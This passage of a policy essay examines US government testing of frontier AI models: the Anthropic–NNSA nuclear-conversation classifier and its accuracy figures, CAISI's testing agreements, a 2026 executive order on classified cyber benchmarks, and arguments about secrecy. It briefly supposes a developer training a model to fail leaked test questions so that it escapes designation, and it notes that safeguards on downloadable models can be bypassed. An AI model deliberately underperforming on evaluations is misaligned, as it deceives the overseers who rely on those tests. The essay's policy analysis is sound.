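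Whatever a court would decide, the Act makes it hard for a developer to test for nuclear risk alone. Anthropic's staff can ask Claude how to build a nuclear bomb, but without clearances they can't compare the reply with real designs. If the reply were correct, they might be holding Restricted Data on an ordinary company computer without knowing it. By contrast, a company testing for biological risk can hire virologists to mark the answers.

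The table compares the Act with the ordinary classification rules, which apply to biology.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Status of new information | Secret | Open |
| What officials must do to change it | Decide that they can release it | Decide that disclosure could damage national security |
| Does secrecy reach private work? | Yes, on the wording of the Act | Not normally, unless the government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it for the government |
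| Who has the expertise? | Mostly weapons laboratories and other cleared staff | Hospitals, universities and companies around the world |

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, largely because the two fields developed differently. The US government built the first atomic bombs in a secret wartime project, so when Congress wrote the first version of the Act in 1946, the government already held most of the knowledge it wanted to protect. Scientists developed microbiology in public and in many countries, mainly to prevent and treat disease. A born-secret rule for dangerous pathogens could stop a hospital from telling other hospitals how a new virus spreads until an official approved the message. US law limits who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, and export controls can restrict sending unpublished technical information abroad, but no statute makes biological knowledge secret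 from the moment somebody discovers it.

### How secret knowledge became a filter

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a classifier, a piece of software that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. They had a problem with secrecy on both sides, because the NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic describes a process that avoided both disclosures:

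1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment.
2. Drawing on that work, the agency wrote a list of indicators that separate possible weapons development from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign.
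5. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether it had labelled them correctly.
6. Anthropic refined the classifier using the agency's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude conversations.

Anthropic's staff could do their part without seeing the classified knowledge behind the list. They learned something from each exchange, but the NNSA's yes-or-no verdicts on 300 prompts revealed very little, at most 300 bits of information, or about 38 characters of ordinary computer text. The list and the written comments could reveal much more, so the NNSA had to decide what was safe to include before it shared them.

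The list is a kind of sanitised finding, but unlike most, it helps Anthropic recognise dangerous conversations without helping outsiders judge how dangerous Claude is. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has a background in nuclear safety and dismissed the project as security theatre. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

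The Progressive case suggests that this argument is hasty, since Morland produced something the government considered secret without using secret documents. But building a bomb also takes engineering, and a model that can summarise the principles may not help with that. The NNSA's red-teaming should have produced evidence on this point, but the findings are secret, so Khlaaf can't check her argument against them and Anthropic can't cite them in a public reply.

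### How well the classifier worked

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

These figures also imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, and they made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts but 3.8% of all prompts. In a test of 300, that would mean about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 benign ones. Eighty is a small number on which to base a claim of no false alarms. Even if the benign prompts were a fair sample of real conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

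Real conversations were harder to classify. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool that provides more context by summarising several flagged conversations together. The company said that the classifier still performed well on real traffic, but did not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for that traffic. A detection rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

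In one check, Anthropic's own red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the artificial test because the red-teamers did not write their prompts with the classifier in mind. But a real attacker would have more reason to disguise the request.

### What other developers were offered

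Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. Anthropic described the project as a blueprint for other developers to follow in partnership with the NNSA, so a company that wanted its own version might still need the agency's help. It is not clear whether any other developer has taken up the offer.

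That help depends on politics. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS News, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The company had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Department of Energy responded by reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, even though the dispute was not about the nuclear tests (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

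Relations have since improved. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists a $150 million commitment to the Genesis Mission, announced in October 2026, and a new agreement to supply Claude to government at a discount. It is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Claude. Anthropic has described the classifier as a past project with the department. Anthropic can run the classifier without the NNSA, but it would struggle to keep the indicators up to date without people who know the secrets behind them.

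### Could the same method work for biology?

Anthropic suggested that other areas of national security could copy the partnership. Software would not be the obstacle in biology, because Anthropic already has protections in place. According to its transparency page, the chemical and biological protections it applied to Opus 5 also cover Claude Sonnet 5.5. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported that the company said in September 2026 it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. A biology partnership would have to add something that Anthropic and the biologists it hires can't supply themselves.

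False alarms would be a more serious problem for a biology classifier than for a nuclear one, because students, doctors and researchers often ask about biology, while Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare. Suppose Claude users have 10,000 nuclear conversations and a million biology conversations, and ten in each group are attempts to make a weapon. A classifier that catches 94.8% of the attempts and has a 1% false-alarm rate would find nine or ten in each group. It would also flag about 100 innocent nuclear conversations, which a small team could read, and about 10,000 innocent biology conversations.

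Better indicators would help only up to a point, because the same biology question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it. Some details of a nuclear weapon have almost no civilian use, so the topic is a strong clue. But a vaccine developer may need to know how a virus enters cells, how it spreads and how to grow it, and an attacker might ask the same questions. Anthropic partly deals with this by exempting some users from its filters, but a list of suspicious topics is little help in deciding whom to exempt.

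Missing a harmful conversation may also matter more in biology. Someone who gets useful advice on a nuclear weapon still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely. Biological materials are usually easier to obtain, although DNA-synthesis companies screen orders and laboratory work takes skill. Ideally, a biology classifier would therefore miss fewer attempts than the nuclear one and also raise far fewer false alarms. These aims conflict for any given classifier, because a stricter setting flags more harmless conversations as well as more harmful ones.

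The list of indicators could itself be dangerous. People already know that bomb design is sensitive, so a broad nuclear indicator may reveal little. But thousands of ordinary biological techniques are public, and an attacker may not know which of them matter. A government list of the important ones would give the attacker some of the expert judgement that textbooks lack. The agency might have to make the indicators too vague to help, or classify them, which would keep them from the uncleared staff building the classifier.

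It is also less obvious who would write the list. The NNSA has long experience with nuclear weapons and is clearly responsible for testing models on them. Knowledge of biological threats is spread across defence, health, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and much of the scientific expertise is outside government. A partnership could easily leave out some of these groups at the start, as the flu review left out the intelligence units.

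The method would work best for requests that have few innocent explanations, such as asking how to get an order past a DNA-synthesis company's screening. An agency might know which tricks people have tried, and could turn that knowledge into an indicator without describing any particular case. This would cover only a small part of the problem, but one on which developers have little information of their own.

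For biology, the agency's checks on artificial prompts would probably be easier to copy than its list of indicators. A developer could write its own indicators with virologists who have no clearances, generate prompts from them, and ask cleared staff which ones the classifier had mislabelled. The developer would learn where its judgement differed from the government's, but not why. The answers would still need careful handling, since a surprising "harmful" verdict on an ordinary-looking question could point to the technique the agency wanted to hide.

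## CAISI and its testing agreements with AI companies

Biology has no equivalent of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), so the US government made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the single civilian office that AI companies deal with. CAISI has to find experts elsewhere in government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. CAISI cannot regulate AI companies, and they choose whether to let it test their models.

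### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together with its British counterpart, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements gave the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on testing.

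A small institute could not employ specialists in every kind of weapon. In November 2024 it therefore convened the TRAINS Taskforce (short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from other agencies. The founding members came from:

- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA)
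- the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the H5N1 experiments

The laboratories and the health institutes could supply biologists, while the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense knew more about threats. Homeland Security had already sent the president a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in April 2024 (Axios, *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity*, 2024).

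The Trump administration kept the unit but renamed it. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that a draft announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". His department said people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick's promise that "we're not going to regulate it". But Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the change a continuation of the core mission in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and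 Innovation*.

MacKenzie seems to have been right about biology. The unit's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, still lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it tests for. The page no longer mentions discrimination or privacy, which the Biden administration had also wanted covered. But it adds other work, such as comparing American AI systems with foreign ones and looking for hidden backdoors, so dropping those topics may not have left more staff for biology.

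The page's title reflects another change of name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reported, and CAISI became CAISSI. Most of its published work uses the older name.

### How a model passes through the system

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the new administration's instructions.

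Suppose one of these companies plans to release a model in six weeks. It gives CAISI access, often to a version with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI's staff test the model, and evaluators from other agencies may take part or comment through the TRAINS Taskforce. A virologist from a national laboratory might notice that an answer that received full marks leaves out a step beginners usually get wrong.

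Testers have to run some tests in a classified environment because the questions would reveal secrets. For example, an intelligence agency may know where a real group got stuck trying to make a biological weapon, and a tester could ask the model for help with that problem. The May agreements support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models will go through classified testing, but NIST's wording leaves it as an option, so CAISI may use it for some models and not others.

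Classification can limit what a company learns from a test. After an unclassified test, CAISI can show the developer the questions, the model's replies and the experts' scores. After a classified one, employees without clearances might hear only that the model gave real help with a sensitive task. Without knowing which replies to block, they might add a filter so broad that it hinders ordinary researchers. An employee with a clearance could see more but could not share the details with uncleared colleagues who train the model.

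The developer then decides what to do with the feedback. CAISI cannot delay the release, and the public learns the result only if the company or the government publishes it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that its testing continued.

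### More than 40 evaluations, but few public results on biology

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not released. NIST did not list the evaluations or report how many covered biology. The figure may include several evaluations of the same model, since the agreements cover testing before and after release. It shows that companies regularly gave CAISI access to their models, but not how thoroughly CAISI tested for biological risk.

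At least three public reports contain a biological result. Two are the joint American and British reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). Both describe tests of research skills, such as working with DNA sequences, as well as tests of hacking and software development. The biological results are better evidence of how useful the models were to biologists than of how much they would help someone make a weapon.

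The third is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI judged it probably the most capable model of that kind at its release and found its safeguards mixed. According to an unverified summary by Tabbit, a website that collects AI test results, the mixed results included biological questions. Those results would show what the model refuses to answer, not what it can do. NIST (2026) notes that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

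CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after NIST published its figure of more than 40 evaluations, so the two joint reports would make up less than 5% of that total. The unpublished evaluations may have produced alarming or reassuring results, or may not have covered biology at all. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The GLM-5.2 report still came out on 17 July, perhaps because it concerned a foreign model.

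### The 2024 memorandum and its missing roadmap

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) divided the testing of AI models among agencies. Companies would take part voluntarily. The table shows who would do what.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | AI Safety Institute | A roadmap within 210 days, from the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the institute; an Energy Department pilot within 270 days |
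| Hacking | AI Safety Institute | NSA, within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy | Department of Energy, within 120 days |

Testing started more slowly in biology than in the other fields. The Energy Department had to finish its first nuclear evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it, but for biology the agencies only had to write a plan and set up a pilot. The caution had some justification, because agencies that had not worked together in this way needed to agree on who would decide what. Homeland Security had to advise on whether each proposed classified test was feasible, supply information about threats and help interpret the results, while the Energy Department would provide the facilities.

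The roadmap also had to consider how to ensure that nobody misconstrued evaluations and simulations as "offensive capability development", the problem that the 2001 disclosures had exposed. The memorandum did not say how to do this. The agencies could, for example, have recorded the defensive purpose of each test in advance, or asked officials from outside the testing agency to check it. They might also have set stricter rules for tests that involved laboratory work and not just a model's written answers. These steps would have been easier to plan before anyone had an alarming result to protect.

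The roadmap was due on 22 May 2025, four months into the Trump administration. There is no public sign that the agencies delivered it. They may have done so privately, since the memorandum required them to share it only with the president's national security adviser.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance. The new memorandum is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly. It directs defence and intelligence officials to develop standard ways of testing AI, but its public text does not mention biology, CAISI or the Commerce Department. A classified annex, due within 90 days, could contain biological tasks.

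CAISI's unclassified work survived because it also rests on instructions from the Commerce Secretary and on the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says the plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that have biological expertise. The May 2026 agreements still allow classified testing.

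Replacing Biden's memorandum removed two useful rules. The old memorandum required every agency that ran or funded AI safety tests to send the results to the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. It also made the institute the main channel for warning a developer that its model could seriously harm the public. Officials may still send results and warnings through the institute, but the new memorandum's public text does not require them to. It also does not require them to guard against a biological test being mistaken for weapons work, even though classified testing is now easier to arrange.

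### The case for a civilian unit

A company that hands over a model without safeguards takes a commercial and legal risk, because the tester could leak its trade secrets or use a bad result against it. CAISI seems a safer recipient than a regulator or an intelligence agency, because it doesn't issue fines or collect intelligence. Five leading developers have signed agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A vice president of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was "the right institutional home" for this work.

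This support is good evidence that companies are willing to work with CAISI, but weaker evidence that its tests are demanding, because a developer may well prefer a tester that can't fail its models. The best evidence that companies trust CAISI is that they often give it versions of their models without safeguards, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected leaks.

A civilian unit can also ask for advice publicly. In October 2024, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) invited outside advice on models that analyse or design biological sequences and chemical structures. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommended a standard set of tests and a forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts could share information.

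Their response included a test that most language-model specialists would not have thought of. The developers of ESM3, a model trained on proteins, compared two versions of it, one trained without potentially dangerous viral sequences. That version was worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but still did reasonably well on other proteins. The comparison used an ordinary performance test and existing laboratory data, so nobody had to make a virus. Question sets would not have worked because these models do not produce written answers.

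A secret programme could hire the same researchers, but they would need clearances first, and other scientists could not correct their methods. CAISI can also recruit AI specialists who might not want to work for an intelligence agency. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led OpenAI's work on model alignment. Hopkins argues that CAISI needs people who know both AI and biology, rather than generalists who run biological tests.

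CAISI also works with outside organisations. It has a contract with SecureBio, and in March 2026 it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to test models while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Its partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, uses a cooperative research agreement of the kind national laboratories use. The partnership has produced a public result called DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

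Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they had labelled as potentially dangerous. Scale's research lead said the company wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get, but a question set can't measure that directly. Scale was able to publish its results even though CAISI's own reports are on hold. The partnership was slow to produce this first test, which came 20 months after the announcement. The government chose to start with chemistry, so biology is still to come.

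### What voluntary access costs

A company can refuse a test or set its own terms, such as which version to send and how much time to allow. Refusals are unlikely to be random, because a company with a worrying model has the most to lose from testing. Suppose developers release ten models in a year, two of them dangerous, and submit all eight safe models but only one of the dangerous ones. CAISI would have tested 90% of the models but only half of the dangerous ones. Readers couldn't detect this gap from NIST's count of completed evaluations, which leaves out the models that companies kept back.

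Supporters of the voluntary system can answer that a refusal would look suspicious now that five leading developers have signed up. The government can also pressure companies in other ways. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so a developer may prefer to cooperate with CAISI before a concern becomes a crisis. A law that forced companies to hand over their models might not secure their full cooperation. Testers need the company's help to remove safeguards and set up tools, and it would be hard to prove that a reluctant company had held something back.

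These answers explain why companies cooperate now, but not what would happen if one stopped. A legal duty to provide access would at least make a refusal visible and punishable. Congress has been considering weaker measures. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law but change little about what it does. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license independent auditors. Developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

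The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary too. Their companies promised to commission independent external assessments and named biosecurity as an area that needs safeguards. These assessments could bring CAISI more work, but Indian Defense News' account does not mention CAISI as an assessor.

CAISI does not need permission to test a model that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2. But a test after release comes too late to stop the model from spreading. The access that companies grant voluntarily matters most before release, when a warning would be most useful.

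### A small budget and borrowed expertise

Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. CAISI's British counterpart has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations in the 20 months after the first agreements, or about two a month. If it spent its entire budget on evaluations at that rate, it would have about $625,000 for each one. That sum would have to cover tests for hacking, chemistry and biology, and nothing would be left for research, standards or the study of foreign models. It would be enough for question sets and agent tasks, but probably not for regular laboratory trials with hundreds of people.

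Hopkins suggests that CAISI should focus on model abilities that could help cause a pandemic, because companies already run long lists of biological tests. This seems sensible, since CAISI adds little by repeating tests that developers can run themselves and more by using knowledge of real threats that developers lack.

CAISI has to rely on other agencies for knowledge of the problems that have stopped real attackers. An intelligence agency may not want to share this knowledge with a Commerce Department unit, and Homeland Security may need its biologists for other work. If they refuse to help, CAISI can still measure whether a model answers difficult questions correctly, but it can't easily tell whether the answers would solve one of those problems.

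Moving CAISI into a department that holds the relevant secrets would solve part of this problem. Some members of Congress have discussed putting it in the Energy, War or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. The Energy Department has secure laboratories and biologists, but it also relies on AI companies' models for its own science. The War Department, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, knows more about enemy weapons, but other countries would be less likely to accept that its biological tests were defensive. A civilian unit that borrows a few experts with security clearances for each test may therefore work better, provided that their agencies are required to lend them.

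### Political pressure on the unit

The case for CAISI depends on its technical staff being able to report what they find. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

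Officials have not always given CAISI's findings much weight. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, but that presidential advisers and business leaders had far more influence than CAISI over the export controls. If so, CAISI cannot promise a company that officials will consider its findings, however careful its work.

In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. By November, AP was reporting that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.

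Critics told AP that the government might soften or suppress the unit's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. An alarming biological result might more quickly reach someone with the power to act on it, but that person might also have political reasons to keep it quiet. If the report stayed unpublished, outside scientists would be unlikely to learn of the result.

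## The June 2026 executive order and the move to classified benchmarks

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a new process for testing AI models before release and gave the main decisions to national security officials. The order gives CAISI no role of its own, although the officials must consult the head of its parent institute, NIST. The order covers only cyber capability, meaning a model's ability to attack or defend computer systems. Using the process as a template for biology is only a proposal. But the order has already affected biological testing, because officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order.

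### What the order sets up

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to produce two things. The first was a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the War Department and the Department of Homeland Security share this job. The War Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government computer systems.

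A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves the threshold to the classified process and gives the final decision to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials. Lawyers writing in WSGR Data Advisor think the director decides whether a particular model qualifies. But the order mentions this decision just after a sentence about setting the threshold, so the director could also be deciding where the threshold lies.

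The second product was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners. Trusted partners, such as power companies or banks, get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The public release might follow weeks later.

Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The final order bars officials from using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Under the order, a developer can therefore refuse to take part and still release a model that the NSA has designated.

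### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Despite the bar on licensing, the government could still force a model offline. Anthropic withdrew two models, from its Mythos and Fable lines, from 12 to 30 June 2026 after the government imposed export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how this will affect companies' compliance.

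The episode began ten days after Trump signed the order, before the voluntary framework existed. Officials could act because the bar on licensing applies only to actions under that section of the order. Export controls rest on other laws, and WSGR Data Advisor describes a covered frontier model as a strong candidate for such controls.

This gives developers a reason to hesitate, because volunteering a model may give officials the evidence they need to restrict it. But early testing could also reveal a problem while the company still has time to fix it, which would be much cheaper than 18 days offline. Developers could decide more easily if they knew what result would lead to a restriction, but that threshold is classified. Shortly before agencies finished the framework, Hess (2026) still listed whether the framework was truly voluntary as an open question in *White House reportedly approaches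 final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said CAISI was still testing models internally.

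The same people described a dispute over who should control testing. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more influence. They also thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the entire administration was working closely together.

If the halt was meant to last only until agencies had carried out the order, it should arguably have ended in August, when the White House said the framework was complete. That month, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The July report on GLM-5.2 and Scale AI's chemistry test in October were partial exceptions, but the public cannot learn from either how much a new American model would help someone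 make a biological weapon.

The order concerns only hacking, but it also reduced what the public can learn about biological risk, because CAISI tests for both and the reported instruction covered its model assessments in general. An unclassified biology result that CAISI might once have published now stays inside the government, even if nobody has decided it is dangerous.

### The confidential framework

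The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a way of testing hacking ability.

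Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to announce that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive", CBS News reported. His announcement is some evidence that the framework is in use, but it reveals little about how demanding the tests are.

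Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out almost everything of interest.

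On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for it:

- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information.
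- Exemption 3 protects information that another law requires or allows agencies to withhold.
- Exemption 5 protects privileged government communications, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision.

The first of these is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified. The report may have been wrong, only some passages may be classified, or officials may have classified the document later. The rules allow later classification under certain conditions, even after someone has requested the document. Exemption 5 is also a slightly odd fit because it does not usually cover policies an agency has adopted, though it could apply if the document is a late draft or contains legal advice.

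As of early November 2026, the framework remained unpublished and CAISI had not resumed regular reports. There was no public sign that officials had added biology to the framework. They could have done so secretly, but the order defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capabilities, so adding a biological threshold would probably require a new instruction from the president.

### Could the same process work for biology?

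Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed extending the designation to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. He argues in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that the government could otherwise miss other dangers until they materialise. This is a good argument for testing models for more than hacking, but it doesn't show that the same agencies and timetable would suit biology.

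The NSA has its own experts on hacking and knows a lot about foreign attackers' methods. No agency has a comparable lead in biology, and giving the NSA the final decision there would make little sense. Any other agency given that decision would need the rest to share what they know, a problem CAISI already has.

Early access for trusted partners would also do less good for biological risks than for cybersecurity. If a model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the bank may be able to fix it within days, before attackers have the same model. A hospital can't do much in 30 days about a possible new pathogen, and developing a vaccine usually takes far longer. DNA-synthesis companies are the best candidates for trusted partners, because they could use the model to find gaps in their screening and close some of them quickly.

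Thirty days is long enough to run question sets and agent tasks, but too short for most laboratory uplift trials. Bearman points out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them. For biological risk, evaluators could start the trials on an earlier version of the model and use the 30 days to check whether the final version is much more capable.

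It would also have to cover different developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview. In biology, university groups build some of the specialised models that design proteins or analyse DNA. These groups can't prepare for rules they haven't read, and they are less likely than OpenAI or Google to have lawyers with security clearances or contacts in the White House.

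The White House addressed biology separately in the September accord, which leaves biosecurity controls to the companies. The government's new Super Intelligence Force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

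### The case for secret benchmarks

The best argument for secrecy is that developers can train a model on a public test. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, the threshold is 70%, and 60 questions leak. A model able to answer 60% of the questions without having seen them might memorise the leaked ones and score 72%, which would be a false alarm. It would be more worrying if a developer that wanted to avoid designation trained a model to fail the leaked questions, because a model able to answer 80% would then score only 56%.

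Max Fenkell, who leads policy at Scale AI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, doing well on the test without having the wider ability. Scale therefore kept data from its chemistry benchmark private, but it published the overall scores and did not classify the whole test. The risk that models will be trained on a test justifies hiding its questions but much less of the other information about it.

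Secrecy can also keep useful information from attackers. They can learn from published scores which model to use or steal. The questions in a hacking test might also reveal which attacks the government knows how to detect. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* gives this as a reason for classifying the benchmark. Biological questions can be sensitive for a similar reason.

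These reasons apply unevenly to the parts of the process:

| | Does secrecy prevent training to the test? | Does secrecy keep useful information from attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and model answers | Yes | Yes, often |
| Threshold | Partly, since a developer could aim just below it | A little |
| Verdict on a model | No | Partly, but developers often publish similar results |
| Rules for taking part | No | Hardly at all |

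The third row is the hardest to decide. If an attacker can already read Anthropic's published scores and threshold verdicts, hiding the government's verdict on the same model protects little. The government's verdict is more sensitive when it contradicts the developer's, for example because officials found a serious danger that the company had missed. In that case, it would be reasonable to delay publishing the verdict while the company improved its safeguards.

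The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Classification limits who may read the material, but it also shows foreign intelligence services that the material is worth stealing.

### Objections to the secrecy

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. I find this hard to rebut. The government could explain which legal powers it relies on, who can take part and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test questions. The June withdrawal makes such an explanation more important, because a developer considering a voluntary test needs to know whether the result could trigger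 compulsory controls.

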